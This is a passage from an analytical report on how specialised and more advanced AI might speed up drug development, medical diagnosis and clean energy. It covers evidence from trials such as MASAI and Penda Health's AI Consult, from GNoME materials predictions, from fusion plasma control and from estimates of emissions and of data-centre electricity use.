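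Marcus therefore wants AI that can reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. A specialised system might be enough; the AI need not be superintelligent or an autonomous agent. He expects that, in the near term, better tools for human researchers will contribute more than radical discoveries by AI.

Better predictions also need better data, which someone has to pay to collect. According to Asimov Press, AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can design drugs that succeed in later ones. Javorsky cites UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, as a model for such data. More intelligent systems could learn more from this data and suggest what to measure next, but they could not replace the measurements.

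Some trials could be shorter if a blood test reliably showed within months whether a treatment was working, because researchers would not have to wait years for the final outcome. Javorsky calls finding and validating such markers the most valuable technical problem in medicine. AI could suggest candidate markers quickly, but researchers would have to confirm each one by comparing it with what eventually happened to patients. Old blood samples and records can shorten that work for existing treatments. However, a marker that worked for those treatments may be misleading for a drug that acts in a new way.

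The supply of patients is a harder limit. If AI produced ten times as many drug candidates, but they were no better than today's, companies would need ten times as many volunteers to test them. If those candidates also had four times the effect, testing whether they worked would take fewer volunteers than today, because each trial could be one-sixteenth the size. The gain from faster discovery therefore depends heavily on whether the additional drugs are also better.

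Developing unprofitable drugs takes money or new rules more than intelligence. Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further trials were hard to justify financially. Governments could pay for such trials, or reward companies for results instead of doses sold. AI could make trials cheaper by handling paperwork and finding suitable volunteers. Today's assistants can already do some of this, but a drug without a paying market would still need a sponsor.

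Legislators and regulators set the rules for approving drugs. Javorsky wants the FDA to give more drugs conditional approval on early evidence, then withdraw them quickly if later trials don't confirm the benefit. Patients would get effective drugs sooner but would also take more drugs that turn out not to work. AI could help regulators monitor the results, but people would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

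Advanced AI's advantage over limited AI in this field would therefore come mostly from choosing better targets. Suppose that specialised tools cut discovery from four years to one but leave the overall success rate at 10%, while advanced AI makes discovery instant and raises the success rate to 30%. If trials and review still take eight years, 100 candidates would yield 10 drugs after nine years with the tools and 30 after eight years with advanced AI. If specialised tools could raise the success rate to 20%, they would deliver half of the 20 additional drugs. The phase 2 record of 4 successes out of 10 is much too small to show whether they can.

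## Diagnosis and everyday care

AI that helps with diagnosis can reach patients sooner than a new drug, because clinics can add it to scans and visits that already take place. Researchers have therefore tested it on far more people. Specialised systems that read medical images have done better so far than general assistants that comment on a clinician's decisions. The assistants have improved written records, but the evidence that they improve patients' health is weak.

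### Reading breast scans with AI

In breast screening, a radiographer takes X-rays of each breast, called mammograms. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, because a single reader misses more cancers. If they suspect cancer, the clinic calls the woman back for more images and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. Most women who are called back do not have cancer.

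In this sequence, AI can score each scan before anyone reads it, or mark suspicious areas for the radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another use, in which any scan the AI flags goes to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists passed it. In each case, someone has to choose the score that triggers action. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for tests.

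### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first large randomised trial of such a system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Transpara, a specialised AI system, scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software.

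The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), the reading figures from an earlier paper by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, and the cancer counts from ecancer, a medical news site.

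| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

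Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result only just meets that standard. Lund University, which led the trial, put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the title of its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is more than the trial established. It is much more certain that AI saved radiologists time.

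### Why more detected cancers may not mean fewer deaths

Finding a cancer early helps only if earlier treatment changes what happens to the patient. Suppose a woman's tumour would cause symptoms at 60 and kill her at 65. If screening finds it at 58 and she still dies at 65, she has survived seven years after diagnosis instead of five, but she has not lived any longer. Screening also finds some tumours that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery or radiotherapy they did not need.

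In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 may reflect chance differences between the groups. The others would have appeared after the two years or never. If all 65 were harmless, counting them inflated the AI group's sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. Without them, it would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and its lead over the standard group would be about half as large.

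The extra cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so, though about half were of the high-grade kind that is more likely to. The other 53 were invasive. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes to suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but harmless tumours also tend to be small and confined to the breast. The next screening rounds would be better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had merely found them earlier.

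*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Few women in a screening programme die of the disease in any one year, so a trial that measured deaths would need many more participants or many years of follow-up.

### The limits of the image

A more capable image reader could find more cancers only if the scans contain signs of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases, while the other 69% looked normal even in hindsight.

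If the same was true in Sweden, perfect reading by human standards would have prevented about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group. The best estimate is that AI-supported reading prevented about 0.21 per 1,000, already more than a third as many.

AI may be able to detect signs of cancer that people can't. In the Norwegian study, Transpara gave its highest score to about 45% of the scans that came before an interval cancer. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on the scans that came before interval cancers. Several AI systems have reached almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian scans, and the study suggests that this may be close to the maximum for AI working alone. Further progress on interval cancers may therefore depend more on other tests, such as magnetic resonance imaging,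 than on more intelligent software.

### Other specialised systems

There is similar evidence for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial didn't measure how many patients later developed cancer.

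Specialised software can sometimes replace a specialist. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, a system that examines photographs of the retina detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it, with no eye doctor checking the results. Although the system works alone, it performs only this one task, so it is a specialised system and not an autonomous agent.

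Diagnostic software matters most where specialists are scarce. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have X-ray machines but hardly any radiologists. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted specialised software in place of human readers when health workers screen people aged 15 or over for the disease with chest X-rays. The software scores each X-ray, and people with high scores then give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which confirms or rules out tuberculosis.

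In a 2021 study, Qin and colleagues tested five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on X-rays, using images from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed local radiologists. Any of them could have halved the number of laboratory tests while still catching more than 90% of cases. The programs did worse in people over 60 and in those who had already had tuberculosis.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, and that the software flags 90% of them and 30% of the healthy people. The laboratory then tests 90 + 2,970 = 3,060 people instead of 10,000, but the software misses 10 cases. A clinic with a fixed supply of tests could screen about three times as many people this way. The additional patients it found would benefit only if it could also treat them, and the study in Dhaka measured the software's accuracy, not patients' health.

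Some specialised systems fail badly. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside its developer had evaluated it. When independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors could not notice this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

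### A general assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most patients and often have no specialist to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. It reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open a red one before continuing. The tool starts automatically, but the officer makes every decision, so it is closer to a general assistant than to an agent.

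*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half of its clinical officers to receive AI Consult. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than officers without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

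Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had follow-up answers from fewer than 40% of patients. OpenAI also paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors who rated the notes.

Staff training seems to have made a large difference. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, showed officers how their response to alerts compared with their peers', and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other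 group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda had also sped up the slow software during the first month, so the coaching can't account for all of the improvement.

### The randomised trial

A second study at Penda tested whether patients' health improved. At the launch, the study's sponsor, the global health nonprofit PATH (2025), said the trial would examine whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as death or persistent symptoms.

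Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only after the adjustment, and both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

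Bilal Mateen of PATH, who co-authored the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A trial with about 70,000 people in each group could detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to about 1.8%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for drug trials. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so any adviser has little room to improve outcomes.

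Independent doctors again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the researchers found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Reviewers considered about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and partly in 57%. The trial offered officers no extra incentives to use the tool.

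### Better notes and better care

A study in Nigeria is a reason to be cautious about ratings based on notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with community health workers at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a general language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient separately and, in the main analysis, rated both plans in random order without being told which was which.

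The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, the share with a missing diagnosis did not change, and the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter. In a selected group of 59 patients, academic doctors who saw only the records found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the model's comments. The doctors who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

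The academic doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. However, the AI could not detect what the health worker had failed to ask or notice, and neither can a reviewer who reads only the notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The health workers also followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones.

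Experiments with written cases make general models look much stronger. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This looks like Gwern's chess example, in which human partners eventually made the result worse. The trial shows that doctors failed to make good use of the model's answers, but not that the model could have replaced them in a clinic, because someone had already questioned and examined the patients and chosen which findings to include.

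Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical situations and work out what was wrong and where to seek help. General AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who used the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

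### Barriers to wider use

Checking a diagnosis often takes nearly as much thought as making one, but when specialised software marks an area on a scan, a radiologist can check it at a glance. People can still trust image software too much. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong far more often than real software's would be, so accuracy probably drops less in ordinary practice.

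Clinicians who use AI may also lose skills. At four centres in Poland, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the decline, and no second study has confirmed it. If the loss of skill is real, a clinic that adopts AI would need a plan for when the software fails.

Staff shortages both encourage and hinder adoption. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep having two people read each mammogram, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. AI that reduces the number of readings needed is attractive to such programmes.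 But a busy primary care clinic has to find time for the kind of coaching that Penda provided.

Some hospitals and clinics need much more new equipment than others. A Swedish hospital can connect the software to its existing computer systems, and Lund University reports that many regions have started to do so. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. Its officers had to open the first version of AI Consult themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper would have to buy computers and a reliable connection before it could use the tool.

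Payment can lag behind approval. The FDA authorised the first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 2018, but American clinics had no specific billing code for such examinations until 2021. Liability is also unsettled. A doctor may be liable for following bad advice from AI or for rejecting good advice. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

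### How much existing systems could still add

Breast screening gives the firmest estimate. A programme that screened a million women a year and got the same results as MASAI would need about 900,000 fewer readings and find about 1,400 more cancers at screening. The best estimate for interval cancers is about 200 fewer, but the confidence interval runs from about 600 fewer to 300 more. Programmes with only one reader per scan would save much less time, and nobody can yet convert these numbers into lives saved.

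Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult, a general assistant, would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The adjusted estimate from the randomised trial is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Over a year, that would be about 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. At 4 cents per patient, the model itself would cost $16,000 a year, which would be cheap even for a small benefit, but this excludes software development, computers and coaching. Before Penda used AI, a system of fixed rules, together with other improvements, had already raised its adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics that start from a lower standard might gain more from AI, or from simple rules.

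Today's systems could therefore still improve diagnosis a good deal, mostly in places that have not adopted them. None of these studies tested an autonomous agent, so they can't show how much more one would help. An agent could do more than an assistant if it questioned patients thoroughly and decided what to examine next, since missing information limited the advice in Kano. Someone would still have to take the blood sample or X-ray, and a clinic would have to be able to provide the treatment.

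## Energy

AI could help supply cheaper and cleaner energy by running existing equipment more efficiently, finding better materials or controlling fusion reactors. Specialised systems already save energy in some buildings and factories, and they have made progress on materials and fusion in research laboratories, though no fusion reactor yet operates as a power station. New technologies could bring larger gains, but they usually take decades to reach most users.

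### Grids, buildings and factories

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Operators decide a day ahead which power stations to run, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, and keep other plants ready in case the forecasts are wrong. Specialised systems can improve these forecasts by learning from past weather and output. For example, the operator of a grid with 10 gigawatts of wind power might keep enough reserve to cover an error of 15%, or 1.5 gigawatts. If better forecasts cut the error to 10%, it would need 500 megawatts less reserve, about the output of one gas-fired power station.

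*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) repeats a claim by Google DeepMind that AI can raise the economic value of wind energy by 20%. The figure comes from wind farms in the central United States that supply Google. A neural network predicted their output 36 hours ahead, which allowed Google to promise deliveries to the grid in advance. DeepMind compared this with making no promises, so the 20% includes the benefit that an ordinary forecast would have brought. The turbines produced no more electricity than before.

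AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A line heats up and sags if it carries too much current, so operators often set a limit that is safe on a hot, still day. Software that predicts the line's temperature lets them raise the limit when the weather is cold or windy. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity in existing lines.

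Buildings provide some of the better measurements of energy savings from limited AI. In 2022, Google and DeepMind reported live tests at two sites where a specialised system controlled the cooling equipment. The system predicted how much energy each possible setting would use, then chose one that used little energy and kept temperatures within limits. Cooling used about 9% less energy than under the usual controls at one site and 13% less at the other. These results fit the estimate in the IEA's *AI and climate change* that better control of heating and cooling can save around 10%.

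Savings are less certain where residents can override the software. In 2022, Brandon and colleagues published a randomised trial of smart thermostats in Californian homes that found no clear reduction in gas or electricity use, largely because people changed the efficient settings.

The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI could save 8% of energy in light industry, such as electronics and machinery, by 2035. Cement works could improve their efficiency by more than 2% by using AI to choose a better mix of fuels. Most of these tasks have a measurable goal and plenty of sensor data, which suits specialised systems.

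Few energy companies make full use of existing AI tools. In a survey described in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Fragmented data and worries about cybersecurity also slow adoption. A general assistant that writes software could ease the skills shortage, but it could not install sensors in an old factory.

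### How GNoME searches for crystals

Better batteries and solar cells depend on materials with unusual combinations of properties, and chemists have tried only a small fraction of the candidates. According to the IEA, they have made less than 0.01% of possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper.

GNoME, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, searches for crystals that should be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how software first generated more than a billion candidates, for example by replacing some atoms in known crystals with similar elements. A neural network then represented each crystal as a network of connected atoms and predicted its energy. Researchers checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics,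 and added the results to the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that DFT found to be stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has lower energy. Suppose the best such mixture has an energy of −50 millielectronvolts per atom. A new crystal at −55 is stable by a margin of 5, while one at −45 should eventually break down into the mixture. GNoME's predictions are off by 11 millielectronvolts on average, so they cannot settle close cases like these without the DFT check, which also has errors.

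DeepMind's GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were no longer stable when also compared with the other new structures, which left 381,000 new stable crystals. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000. The new crystals included 528 promising lithium conductors, which might be useful in batteries. In DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) presented the stable crystals as materials that could power future technologies.

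The predictions had some experimental support from the beginning, since 736 of the structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) later identified 17 GNoME structures that chemists had recently made. These matches show that some predictions are right, but not how many others would fail if someone tried to make them.

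### What happened in the laboratory

Cheetham and Seshadri, two experienced materials chemists, found little evidence of GNoME compounds that were new, believable and useful (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, 2024). They picked ten entries at random and found a close relative of every one among known crystals. About 11% of the roughly 385,000 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use. They also object to calling the entries "materials", a word chemists usually keep for compounds with some demonstrated use.

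Their most important criticism concerns how atoms are arranged. DFT describes a crystal at absolute zero, where every atom has a fixed place. At the temperatures chemists use to make crystals, similar elements such as terbium and samarium tend to mix at random. A crystal that looks new in the database may therefore be a disordered version of a known one.

The same problem affected A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that Berkeley Lab tested using some of GNoME's calculations. A-Lab uses AI to plan recipes and robots to carry them out, so it acts autonomously within a narrow task. In 2023, its developers reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none were new, mainly because the products were probably disordered forms of known compounds. The developers later corrected the count to 36 of 57 and explained that the targets had been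 new to their software.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, recount this dispute and report their own attempt to make 34 compounds that large databases listed as stable or nearly so. These databases use the same kind of calculation as GNoME, so the experiment indirectly tests GNoME's predictions. Ten of the compounds were disordered and 11 separated into several substances. Only three were both new and ordered as a database had predicted. All three contain a lot of platinum, so they are unlikely to make energy cheaper.

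Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder and also passed two stability checks. Eight of those 11 formed an ordered structure at or near the lowest predicted energy, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues worked out these criteria from their own results, so other chemists still have to test them on new compounds. The group also used the general model Claude to write analysis code and search the literature, while people directed the work and made the final decisions.

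Di Gianluca and colleagues describe another team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds after restricting its search to one chemical family whose rules chemists understand well. This is evidence that expert knowledge can considerably improve a list of candidates. A more capable model might apply such knowledge across all of chemistry, which would be an advantage over a system that only predicts energies, but better specialised filters might achieve much of the same gain.

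Other groups are also choosing compounds to test. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues used a specialised model to select candidates from GNoME and two other databases, and made 7 of 16 candidates in three days. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that six of those seven were already known. *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME* (2026) describes work on one of GNoME's predicted compounds as part of a search for magnets without rare-earth elements.

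Even a useful new material needs a factory that can make it cheaply and customers who trust it. The IEA finds that technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to the first commercial product, and another 20 to reach a mass market.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A fusion reactor would produce heat by joining hydrogen nuclei, as the Sun does. The most developed design, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. The plasma must reach more than 100 million degrees without touching the walls, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

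In 2022, Degrave, Felici and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a neural network that controlled the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma's position, current and shape close to a target, then used it on the real machine without further training. The network read 92 measurements and adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and at one point kept two separate plasmas in the chamber. Conventional controllers had already produced most of these shapes, but engineers had to design a set of controllers for each one. With the new method, they only had to specify the shape they wanted.

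Another experiment dealt with tearing, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, so that heat escapes and the plasma may collapse. Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the risk of tearing. A second network learned to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the predicted risk below a limit. The first network could predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to act. The plasma stayed stable under this control but became unstable in a comparison run without it. The published results cover only a few runs on one machine.

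Both controllers are specialised systems. A large general model would be too slow to send commands that have to arrive every ten-thousandth of a second, but it could help engineers design the reactor or write its software.

Controlling the plasma is only one of the problems fusion engineers have to solve. In the best tokamak result so far, at JET in the UK in 1997, the plasma released about two-thirds as much fusion energy as was put in to heat it. A power station would have to produce many times more energy than it takes in. Its inner walls would have to survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and its exhaust system would have to withstand intense heat.

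A fusion power plant would have to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, from lithium. A reactor producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock, and nobody has yet made tritium this way on the necessary scale. AI could quickly suggest better materials for the reactor's walls, but engineers would still have to expose them to neutrons for years to find out how long they last.

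### Estimates of avoided emissions

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. This is about 4% of the 35 billion tonnes that burning fuel released in 2024. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes a slightly broader IEA estimate of around 5% of energy-related emissions.

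The calculation starts with savings partly observed at real sites and assumes that most companies in each sector adopt the same applications. The IEA writes that no current trend ensures this adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings. For example, if driverless cars led people to give up trains and buses, emissions could rise even though each car used less fuel.

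Stern and colleagues estimate a much larger reduction, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as well as CO2. They rate clean technologies on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, and use the history of similar products to convert each combination of ratings into a market share. They then decide how much AI would improve the ratings. Current emissions and the history of those products are observed, but the reductions are modelled. The data are not public, and the estimate leaves out rebound effects.

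Almost all of the difference between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes comes from how many people replace meat and dairy with alternative proteins. Road vehicles contribute 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, and electricity generation contributes 1.8 billion. The electricity figure assumes that AI can raise the output of existing solar and wind capacity by up to 20%, mainly through better grid management, which can recover power that would otherwise be wasted. If the whole 20% came from recovered power, grids would have to be wasting a sixth of what their turbines and panels could generate. Most large markets have wasted only a few percent, although the share can grow as they add more solar and wind.

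Both estimates concern AI much like today's, so they describe what limited AI might add. The IEA explicitly leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring in the next decade, and advanced AI would be expected to do best at producing those.

### AI's own electricity use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. It expects their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, a quarter of the emissions cuts it considers possible from using AI in industry, transport and buildings. The cuts are less certain because they depend on thousands of other companies changing how they operate, while a data centre causes emissions whenever it runs on fossil power.

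Specialised systems usually need less energy than general ones for the same narrow task, because each use requires less computation. In tests published in 2024, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell found that general models often used at least ten times as much energy as models trained for a single task, such as sorting text into categories. However, training each specialised system also takes energy. Suppose that training takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and that each use then takes 0.1 watt-hours instead of the 1 watt-hour that an existing general model needs. The specialised system saves energy overall only after about 1.1 million uses. Software that controls thousands of buildings could easily reach that number, but a calculation that one laboratory needs twice would not.

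The type of task can affect AI's energy use even more than the size of the model. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, and a simple text query now uses very little. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and autonomous agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query. Limits on agents could therefore slow the growth in electricity demand considerably, but they would also prevent any useful work the agents would have done.

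### Does AI make climate change worse?

In August 2026, Ye, Tol and Wang published *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, a preprint that adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Their model includes emissions from computing and savings from AI applications. It also counts the emissions added when AI speeds up economic growth, which the estimates by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues leave out.

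In one version of the model, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it causes a new industrial revolution, with income per person growing by 4.1% a year in 2100. The table shows how AI changes annual emissions in 2100 in each version if climate policy remains weak. The savings from AI applications are the difference between the published total and the other two figures.

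| Change in 2100, billion tonnes of CO2 | Modest growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| AI applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | +14.4 | +49.3 |

In Ye and colleagues' model, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest version and 0.8°C in the other. Present AI investment and data-centre emissions are observed, but all later figures come from the model and its assumptions. Ye and colleagues assume that AI applications cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, which is between the IEA's figure and that of Stern and colleagues.

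The result depends heavily on the assumption that climate policy is weak. Even without the extra growth from AI, emissions in 2100 are 61.8 billion tonnes, far above today's level. The carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, which would bring it to only about $43 by 2100. In the industrial-revolution version, computing alone emits more than all the fuel the world burns today, which would be unlikely if data centres ran mostly on clean power. In the model, AI also cannot make conventional emission cuts cheaper, for example by inventing a better battery.

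People in the model are better off with AI, despite the paper's title. Under weak climate policy, climate damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest version and a quarter in the other version. With the best carbon tax, these losses fall to about 4% and 1%. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for a carbon tax than for limits on AI, since slower growth would reduce emissions at a far higher cost in income.

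### Permits, grids and politics

Some critics think AI is largely irrelevant to clean energy. Hansson, in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, an opinion article for the magazine *Physics World*, argues that people have known the solutions to climate change, including phasing out fossil fuels, for decades, but that short-term profit keeps them from acting.

Delays in building support part of this argument. At the end of 2024, US developers were waiting to connect about 2,300 gigawatts of new generation and storage to the grid, more than the capacity of all American power stations. Projects often wait several years. If a solar farm needs four years for permits and a grid connection and one year for construction, a better panel makes its electricity cheaper but does not help it open sooner. AI companies face the same obstacle, and the IEA reports that American data-centre developers are planning their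 own gas-fired plants because grid connections take so long.

AI can reduce the delay by speeding up the technical studies that each connection requires, or by fitting more power onto existing lines, but it cannot decide whether a village should accept a new line or who should pay for it. Money is also a constraint in many poor countries. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. They suggest that AI could help investors judge risks there, though more accurate risk estimates will not attract investment if the risks really are high.

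Hansson underrates the political effect of better technology. Solar generation grew from about 30 terawatt-hours in 2010 to about 2,000 in 2024, largely because panels became much cheaper. Governments find it easier to support clean energy when it saves money. Some necessary technologies are also unfinished. In 2023, the IEA calculated that about 35% of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market, down from almost half in its 2021 estimate.

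Advanced AI would have its clearest advantage over limited AI in developing these unfinished technologies. If development took as long as it has in the past, a material invented in 2030 would first go on sale after 2060. Even if advanced AI cut those 30 years to 10, the first power stations to use the material would still need sites, permits and grid connections in 2040.

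## Food and farming

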